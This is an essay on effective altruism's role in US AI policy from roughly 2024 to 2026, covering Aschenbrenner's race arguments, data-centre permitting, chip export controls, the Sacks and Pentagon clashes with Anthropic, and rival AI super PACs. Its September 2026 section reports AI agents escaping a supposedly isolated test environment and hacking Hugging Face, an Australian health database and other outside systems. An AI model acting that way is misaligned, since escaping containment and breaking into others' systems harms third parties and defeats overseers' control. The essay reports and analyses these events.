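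Kannegieter (2024) objected in *Lawfare* that the claim of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The military comparison also needs scrutiny, because it assumes that factories can turn designs into weapons almost as fast as computers produce the designs. Aschenbrenner expected robots to do the manufacturing, so his argument depends on a forecast about robotics as well as one about AGI.

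His most immediate request to government concerned electricity. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he extended the recent growth of the computer clusters that companies use to train their largest models, and got these rough figures:

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power needed | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $500 million | 10 megawatts | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 100 megawatts | 100,000 homes |
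| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | The Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | A small or medium-sized US state |
| 2030 | More than $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | Over 20% of US electricity production |

American electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in the previous decade. Aschenbrenner blamed permits, utility regulation, rules for transmission lines and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve or pay for it. He wanted the country to burn much more natural gas or, failing that, adopt "a broad deregulatory agenda" for cleaner sources. Otherwise, he warned, companies would build their computing clusters in Middle Eastern autocracies. He said he would prefer clean energy, but that building the clusters in America was "simply too important for US national security".

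He did not want light regulation for AI itself. In *The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be in charge of building AGI, probably through something like defence contracts. The laboratories would merge, the researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He thought no chief executive should have sole command of such a weapon, and the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a similar question in 2026. He compared the crisis to fighting a war and thought ordinary safety rules would be too slow for it. The governments that later joined the race mostly adopted his case for power and permits, but left out the state control that he thought would make the race survivable.

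### A Manhattan Project for AGI

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a government crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Aschenbrenner's essay brought the idea into the mainstream. Five months after he published it, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it said "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". All 12 commissioners, from both parties, approved the report.

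To help industry, the commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give goods that AI developers need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first. A chip factory would then have to fill an AI laboratory's DX order before a hospital's ordinary one.

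The commission offered almost no evidence that China was in the race to AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the military software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The full report runs to nearly 800 pages and mentions AGI only a few times, in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. China had announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target was an industry worth a trillion yuan, an ordinary industrial ambition. A government may keep its real plans secret, so Helberg could still have been right.

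In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time. Asked whether people could lose control of AGI, he replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His reply addresses who should control AGI, but the nationality of the laboratory matters much less if nobody can control it. The commission's vice-chair, Randall Schriver, said in the same article that he was not worried about the Trump administration's retreat from regulation. He would worry more if Americans were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

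Some military writers wanted both to win the race and to avoid extinction. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, called for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to achieve both aims. Congress did not create the programme within a year of the commission's proposal. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and likened it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research using federal laboratories' data and computers, and acquiring AGI was not its stated goal.

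### Permits, land and power

In his last week in office, Joe Biden signed an order that opened federal land to very large data centres and sped up their permits, on condition that they ran on clean energy. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, complained that this condition ruled out natural gas unless the plants captured their carbon, which nobody could arrange in time. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* cited foreign competition as a reason to create special zones for building AI infrastructure, pointing to Gulf states with trillion-dollar funds and a $140 billion commitment by the Bank of China.

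On 21 January 2025, Trump's second day in office, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend $500 billion with their partners on data centres over four years. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told Trump to expect AGI during his term, according to Tech Policy Press' *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said, and superintelligence would then solve problems that people had never thought they could solve. The money was private, but Trump promised to use emergency powers to help the companies get electricity, including from their own power plants.

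Britain's government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan eight days earlier. Its author, the investor Matt Clifford, had helped to organise the Bletchley summit on AI safety. He now wrote that if AI kept improving at its current pace, it could be the government's "single biggest lever" for achieving its aims. Keir Starmer accepted all 50 of his recommendations. They included "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get planning permission and grid connections sooner, and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030. Clifford's case rested mainly on economic growth, so it didn't depend on AGI arriving soon.

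In the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump's officials wrote that the country was in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. They proposed federal land for data centres, new exemptions from NEPA, and less federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. The same day, Trump signed an order on permits that exempted some federal funding for data centres from NEPA and made large projects eligible for FAST-41, a fast-track programme in which agencies must commit to a timetable. He also told the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules under four laws covering clean air, clean water, toxic chemicals and contaminated sites. Judith Barish, who directs a coalition of labour and environmental groups, called this "horrifying" in *Trump's AI plan is a massive handout to gas and chemical companies*.

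The NEPA exemption may not save much time. The environmental consultancy ESA pointed out in *President Trump Targets Accelerating Artificial Intelligence Deployment in Recent Executive Actions* (2025) that the agency funding a project often coordinates the other agencies involved, and may stop doing so if it has no review of its own. Federally funded projects would still need a separate review of their effects on historic sites.

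Companies that warned of catastrophe from AI wanted the same help. Anthropic asked the government to lease military and Energy Department land for data centres, which would avoid state and local zoning, and to speed up NEPA reviews of geothermal, gas and nuclear plants.

By then officials were using the race to answer objections from well outside AI policy. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said losing it was a greater danger than climate change. When E&E News asked why his department was cancelling clean energy projects if the country needed more power to win, a spokesperson did not answer the question, and said that anyone who could not see the importance of winning "probably shouldn't be reporting on this issue".

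### AI Now and the case against AGI as a goal

In 2025 the AI Now Institute criticised this kind of reasoning, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. It cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had dismissed the climate damage from data centres by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, whereas AGI might solve it. AI Now observed that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would solve the problem.

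The reasoning resembles the longtermist arithmetic that other critics attack, but here the harm that looks small is dirty air or a delayed safety rule. An official who wants an exemption should still be able to estimate how many months it would save and what those months are worth, and Burgum's spokesperson gave neither estimate.

AI Now also argued that talk of a race to AGI benefits the companies that have bet on ever larger models, because investors keep funding them while a breakthrough seems close. The institute's *Too Big to Fail* added that the dominant firms were asking for public investment and looser regulation to make their expansion less risky. It accused both the Biden and Trump administrations of acting as the industry's "chief enabler". That is harsh on Biden, who had also required developers to report their safety tests.

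AI Now cited the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a precedent. Ronald Reagan's administration, afraid that Japan would dominate AI, spent a billion dollars on it and missed its own targets. AI Now also relied on an early 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models improved so much in the following year and a half that the survey is a poor guide to what is possible now. In Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a critic of AGI as a goal noted another finding, which depends less on forecasts, that 77% of respondents would prioritize designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

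That critic had co-written a similar proposal, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a later agreement with Microsoft, it reportedly defined AGI as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A minister who subsidises "AGI" could therefore be funding work towards either goal.

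Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that vagueness also harms the science. A researcher who never states what result would count as failure can read almost any experiment as progress. A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for. They call this delay "generality debt" because somebody has to do the postponed work later. They recommended that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and involve more people in choosing them, including experts from other fields and people affected by the results.

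An obvious reply is to define AGI better. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, had proposed levels of AGI modelled on the levels of automation in cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conceded that such work might avoid some of the problems, but they doubted it would be enough, because "intelligence" and "general" carry such strong associations that people read utopia or doom into them however carefully a paper defines them.

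The advice would suit a government better than a company. A government can pay for a stated result, such as a cheaper way of testing drugs, and check later whether it got one. But the firms building the largest models use their own money, and they would keep building them even if academics stopped using the term AGI.

### Chip controls and the charge of warmongering

On 7 October 2022 Biden's Commerce Department barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, or the machines for making them, without a licence. The first version of the rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data very quickly, because training a large model means linking thousands of chips. Nvidia slowed the links on some of its chips and kept selling them to China until the government extended the rule to cover them a year later.

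Jacobin accused effective altruists of being behind the export controls, which it said "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Senior White House officials had belonged to CSET and, while there, had spoken and written about using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. The personnel record supports part of this account. Saif Khan, for instance, wrote for CSET about restricting chipmaking equipment and then joined the National Security Council.

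Others also wanted the controls, and some had started earlier. Trump's first administration cut the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC off from much American chip technology, and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on such machines. Congress had given the commission the task of maintaining the American advantage in AI, according to its *Final Report*. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, was one of its 15 members, so the commission was not wholly separate from CSET. But Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, hardly needed a think tank to persuade him to seek "as large of a lead as possible" over China. CSET's experts probably had more effect on the design of the controls than on the decision to confront China. CSET's *2024 Annual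 Report* (2025) describes the centre's work as data-driven analysis for decision-makers.

Some defenders of the controls argue from security, saying that advanced chips help China's armed forces design weapons and its police watch citizens. Others argue from safety, saying that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. If American researchers found worrying behaviour in a new model and needed six months to understand it, they would still be 18 months ahead if they had started with a two-year lead. With a lead of only two months they would fall behind, so they would be tempted to press on. Aschenbrenner made this argument at length, and Dario Amodei also defended the controls in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones.

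The safety defence works only if the leader uses its lead to slow down. American companies also race one another, and a two-year lead over China would not help OpenAI wait six months if Anthropic or Google were two months behind. Aschenbrenner saw this, which is partly why he wanted the laboratories to merge. He also doubted that chip controls would hold China back for long. He thought Huawei's chips were only two or three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and that China could build power plants faster and steal American methods.

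### Palladium's warning to the safety movement

By imposing chip controls, Washington also shows the Chinese government that it thinks AI could decide the balance of power. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who opposes slowing AI down, objected to the whole safety movement because it convinces powerful people of AI's potential. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that its members had already made this mistake with software entrepreneurs and were now repeating it with governments. They told the entrepreneurs that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and the entrepreneurs founded DeepMind and OpenAI to build it. He expected the American government to develop AI for the military, as it had done with other powerful technologies for a century, and probably to use the same researchers.

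He said that in 2013 he had warned two leaders of the rationalist movement, including the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, that publicity could speed up the research. Both agreed that it might well do so, but neither seemed much interested in whether it would. He also argued that delay is worthless unless governments become more competent in the meantime, and he thought American institutions were getting worse.

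His history explains well how the first laboratories began, but he overstates the rule he draws from it. The United States, for example, gave up its biological weapons in 1969, though only after developing them for decades. He also claimed that advocates of slowing down could name almost no mechanism by which it would help. Aschenbrenner's six months of extra safety work is one, whether or not it would succeed. So far, Washington has mostly helped private companies build faster, which falls short of the military takeover that Landau-Taylor predicted.

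Some effective altruists still felt responsible. When the USCC called for its Manhattan Project, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wrote in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* about crying all day, and added, "And we contributed." Another commenter there suspected that Ivanka Trump had done more to promote the idea by sharing Aschenbrenner's essay online.

### Would the race have happened anyway?

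One way to judge the movement's responsibility is to ask which parts of the race would have happened over the past few years without the movement's warnings.

Companies have reason to invest in data centres even if they don't believe in superintelligence. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* attributes their impatience for power to competition between leading developers and fast-growing demand for AI services. Elon Musk's xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis centre, at a far higher cost per unit of electricity, because connecting to the grid would have taken too long. Even Aschenbrenner expected companies to spend on this scale only if they saw a return. He calculated that if a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paid $100 a month for an AI assistant, it would earn Microsoft more than $100 billion a year.

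National rivalry would also remain. Reagan's officials worried about Japanese AI long before effective altruism existed, and China set its goal of world leadership in 2017 in a plan about industry. Most of the exemptions would probably have been granted too, since Trump was cutting environmental rules for many industries unrelated to AI.

The movement's ideas made more difference to the timing and language. Without them, DeepMind and OpenAI might have started later or aimed lower, and commercial pressure would have taken longer to build. The belief that a lead of a few months could decide the world's future came largely from the same circles, and without it a congressional commission would have been less likely to ask for a Manhattan Project. However, Kuiken and Schriver cited China, not safety, as the reason for racing.

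Trump's decisions suggest that he did not fully share that belief. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That is a sensible way to compete for a market, but it is hard to reconcile with the belief that the chips are parts for a decisive weapon.

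## 2025–2026: The US government turns against effective altruism

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In 2023 the people who accused AI companies of using fear to shape regulation were mostly investors and scientists with little power over policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had more power as President Trump's chief adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups.

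Sacks was answering Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had just shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His requests were milder than this language, as he wanted AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

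Amodei (2025), the company's chief executive, gave its full answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 but had also proposed an early version of its exemption for smaller companies. He said Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm its own customers. He preferred one federal standard to differing state laws. On China, he thought the real danger was selling it American chips, and he said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies.

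The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. The point about customers is weaker, because a start-up that trains its own large model is a competitor. The best evidence against Sacks's wider claim is the Senate's 99–1 rejection of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, a vote Amodei mentioned in passing. Anthropic had opposed the ban, but opposition that broad had many sources besides one company's lobbying. New York's legislature had also passed the RAISE Act even though Clark worried that it was too broad.

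In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to the effective altruism movement, arguing that its donors formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that these donors had spent more than $1 billion, and on a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

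The poll shows a gap between the two countries but not its cause. They also differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so Sacks would need to show that distrust rose where the donors' message reached people. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". A message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran a month before Sacks's post supports him, as Americans ranked warnings about extinction last of six themes. If donor-funded stories about extinction had caused Americans' distrust, those warnings should have ranked higher.

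Amodei went to Washington in early December to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, described the trip as an attempt to repair strained relations. Sacks continued his argument in January, warning that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose its race with China (Fortune (2026)). Relations became much worse within weeks over a different matter.

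### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had been a military supplier since at least July 2025, when the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its Claude models also ran on classified networks through the software company Palantir. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons with no human in control, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not accept those limits. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon.

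Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as quoted by Forlini. But Amodei's two conditions had little to do with the movement's distinctive ideas, since neither depends on longtermism or on any forecast of AGI. A civil liberties lawyer might have asked for the first, and an engineer who thought the models too unreliable to choose targets might have asked for the second. Both concern harms that AI ethics researchers have warned about for years.

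Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had testified beside Sam Altman in 2023, thought Amodei was right to refuse but blamed the safety movement for the confrontation. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who proclaimed AGI to be near gave the AI companies free publicity. Officials took these people seriously because they seemed independent of the companies, and came to think that language models were critical to the nation's survival. A government that believes this will not let a supplier set conditions. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thought that the doomers' claims "whet Hegseth's appetite" and that the doomers had never allowed for an official as impulsive as Hegseth.

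Ben Landau-Taylor had made the same objection in general terms a year earlier, and the Pentagon dispute comes closest to a real case of it. But Marcus offers no evidence of what Hegseth had read or believed, and says only that hype may explain his aggression "in part". A simpler explanation is that armed forces dislike contractors who tell them how to fight. The Pentagon would probably have objected to a drone manufacturer that tried it. Officers who already used Claude on classified work could also judge its value for themselves. Marcus's list of what language models cannot do dates from summer 2025, and the models have improved so much since then that a defence secretary could easily want them without hype.

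Marcus and Sacks also blame the same people for opposite results, since Sacks thinks their warnings are slowing American AI down and Marcus thinks they have sped it up. The warnings could do both by attracting money to AI companies and support for laws that restrict them. But a critic who says the movement has had one large effect on the pace of AI should be able to say whether it sped AI up or slowed it down.

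### September 2026

The quarrel reached the general public after OpenAI disclosed in July that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

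Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Public attention to the subject surged, according to the newsletter.

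Company heads including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk then called for slower development after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Amodei also called for a slowdown. This was a new position for most of them. In 2025, Altman had still opposed requiring government approval before release.

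Trump answered on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax" and promising that robots would not be taking over. Scribner reports that on social media he compared fears of AI to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to his impeachments. The Defense Department's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described a wider effort to present effective altruists as the enemy.

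The effective altruist label fitted some of the people who had just called for a slowdown better than others. OpenAI had once taken money from Open Philanthropy, while two of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had ties to the movement. Forlini reports that the administration feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown might bring down a stock market held up by AI shares. By attacking effective altruism, officials could discredit concerns about AI without discussing AI. The movement was also easy to portray as an out-of-touch elite. In a 2024 survey by the Effective Altruism Forum, 70% of its members leaned left, 75% were white and almost 69% were male, with an average age of 32. Some members had argued for open borders.

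On 18 September subscribers to AI chatbots also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers will need evidence of an actual agreement, because American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to produce less but allows them to say separately that they would like everyone to slow down.

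Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the laboratories could discuss safety together. His request can support either side, because it suggests both that he wanted a joint slowdown and that he did not think he could legally arrange one yet. Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

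### The memo

In the week after the lawsuit, a memo about effective altruism by an outside political adviser to Trump began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, report that he called the movement cultish and said it had "built the AI-doom pipeline". He claimed it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He also brought up abortion, veganism, legal rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried.

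The adviser exaggerated views that some effective altruists really hold. The movement usually counts a foreigner's life as equal to a citizen's, not more valuable. But effective altruists usually give to charities abroad, because a dollar saves more lives in a poor country than in a rich one, and a nationalist can fairly object to that. Some members also worry about shrimp, which they think may suffer and which people farm and catch in enormous numbers. None of this bears on whether advanced AI is dangerous, and people who eat meat, oppose abortion and give only to American charities may still want to know why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

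The memo named Amodei as one of the builders of the movement's network. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it listed his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the former role of her husband, Holden Karnofsky, as head of an AI safety philanthropy. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy opponent because of his politics, and that White House officials thought Anthropic employed too many Democrats and "strange Californians". One official had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". These remarks suggest that party and personality mattered about as much as any philosophy. But a Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told the reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

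### Trump softens his tone

Trump's own statements on AI changed during October and November. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

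His language changed more than his policy. In June he had already signed an order inviting developers to submit new models for voluntary government testing. He did not withdraw the order when he called the danger a hoax, or make testing compulsory when he said he could accept guardrails. His tone began to change a month before the midterm elections, so his party's losses cannot have caused the change, though fear of losing might have.

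### Were the warnings coordinated?

In late October the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published a different explanation for the summer's events. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged "a premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. He argued that they had exploited the Hugging Face break-in, the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and Coxon's resignation. Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who wrote the 2010 cosmist manifesto, has also claimed that the warnings were coordinated.

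Two people who both call for a slowdown after reading about the break-in share a belief and a reason to voice it, but they have not coordinated. If they then write a letter together, collect signatures and name the groups that helped, they are organising openly, as trade unions and chambers of commerce routinely do. A premeditated campaign would require a plan made in advance that the public could not see.

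Wang documents the letter best. Part of his evidence is the organisers' own statement that they had received help from two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. He then traces the people behind Guidelight. Page Hedley, one of its leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016. Hedley was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley also advises a forecasting institute funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. These links are real, and readers of the letter would not have learned about them from the names of the two non-profits. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out such connections, so critics have some reason to look for them.

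His other links are weaker. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked for the Roots of Progress Institute, but that group promotes technological progress and is unlikely to train people who want less of it. Adler had also donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Anthropic through another group. The donation shows which side he was on, but he had already signed his name to that position.

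Wang also points to Congress, where Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited the break-in two days after it became public. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his own AI bill the same day. Two days is little time to write a bill, so Lieu's staff or somebody else had probably prepared much of the text earlier. Legislators often keep drafts ready for an event that will win them attention, and advisers in Washington often offer them prepared bills. It would matter more if an outside group had written the text and neither the group nor Lieu had said so, but Wang does not show that.

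He notes that both men had taken donations from Anthropic, which ranked first among Obernolte's contributors and second among Lieu's. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so such rankings count donations from a company's employees and its political action committee. Anthropic's committee had given $62,000 to all campaigns combined, compared with $893,000 from Google's, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a site that compiles federal election filings.

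Several facts count against a single plan. The main incident involved OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI did not want the publicity. Coxon accused Anthropic of irresponsibility just as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which its leaders were very unlikely to have arranged. Musk and Altman had spent the spring fighting each other in court. A shared reaction to an alarming incident explains why all these people spoke up within two months, even if they did not trust one another.

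Wang has therefore shown that effective altruists helped to organise a letter and that many of the people involved know each other, but not that anyone planned the warnings as a whole. Messages from before 21 July that discussed how to use the next accident would show such planning, as would evidence that someone helped Coxon to time the resignation. The antitrust case might produce some of this evidence about the company leaders, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents if their case gets far enough.

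By this standard, the administration's campaign against effective altruism was also coordinated. Several officials used the same theme in the same week, and an outside adviser wrote talking points for them. Such coordination is ordinary politics too, and neither it nor the *Pacing the Frontier* letter's list of helpers is much evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### The movement replies

The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement's groups and conferences but does not direct them. It treated the attacks as an opportunity. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said that "people are curious to learn about us now" and cited attendance at a mid-October conference in New York, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He admitted that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to sincerely misunderstand them, and that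 its members could explain them better.

Robinson also objected to equating effective altruism with AI safety. He said AI got the most emphasis at present, but global health and development had received much more money for many years. This answers critics who think the movement exists to frighten people about AI better than it answers those who worry about its influence on AI policy, since a smaller sum can have a large effect in a field with few other donors. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told" as a result.

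Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay about a stranger's duty to save a child drowning in a pond helped to inspire the movement, was less conciliatory. He replied to the Pentagon's post on 20 October in Jamil's newsletter. He contrasted the lives that effective altruists' donations are expected to save with the deaths that researchers attribute to the administration's cuts in foreign aid. He rejected the label "doomer" and said that AI could go well. But he thought the movement deserved credit for warning, a decade earlier, that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted. As examples, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, a break-in by an OpenAI agent at Australia's public health insurance database, and hacks by Anthropic's agents.

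Those incidents support the modest form of the warning. Capable agents pursued goals that nobody had given them and got past the barriers meant to contain them. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI might end humanity, because an agent that can break into a database may be very far from one that nobody can stop. Jamil's page also supports the critics on one point. Singer writes with pride that effective altruists "inspired" the heads of the AI laboratories to call for a slower pace, which is close to what Wang alleges.

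Singer also cited *The Economist* for the finding that most people who know the movement's principles support it. People who choose to learn about a charity movement are more likely than others to approve of it, so the finding is weak evidence of how much support the movement would have if the whole country knew about it.

### Are Anthropic's leaders effective altruists?

Anthropic responded to the memo mostly by denying a connection to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the principles that Claude follows, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has told interviewers he is not a member of the movement.

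Effective altruism has no membership list, and a person belongs to it mainly by saying so. In that sense, the Amodeis' denials settle whether they are members. There is strong evidence, however, that the movement helped create Anthropic. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, and most of Anthropic's early capital came from donors close to the movement. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who has since distanced himself from it.

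Axios reported that Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as one of the movement's founding fathers, which overstates his role. The founders were philosophers in Oxford, and Amodei was an AI researcher in California who knew and advised people in the movement. But the company's denials also leave a misleading impression. It called effective altruism "not a theme", though the movement supplied much of its early money and several of its early staff. The Amodeis might have changed their minds, or never liked the name. They also had practical reasons to keep their distance after FTX collapsed, and stronger ones once the White House was using the name as an insult.

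### Rival election funds

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Anthropic became a major backer of a rival network, Public First. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table shows what the committees had spent on candidates by 11 November 2026, according to PaidForPolitics, and their backers and aims, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

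| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Spent through its Democratic arm | $19.7 million | $18.9 million |
| Spent through its Republican arm | $16.3 million | $7.9 million |
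| Total | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |

Stan cites a higher count from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which puts AI groups' spending at $79 million across 68 seats. It is probably higher because it includes more committees. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups by late September, some of which do not disclose their donors. Sacks's picture of a rich doomer lobby facing a defenceless industry is wrong on any of these counts. The side that wanted light regulation spent about a third more on candidates. The main backer of the side that wanted safeguards was also an AI company, so critics who dislike corporate money in politics can object to both sides.

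The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He still lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

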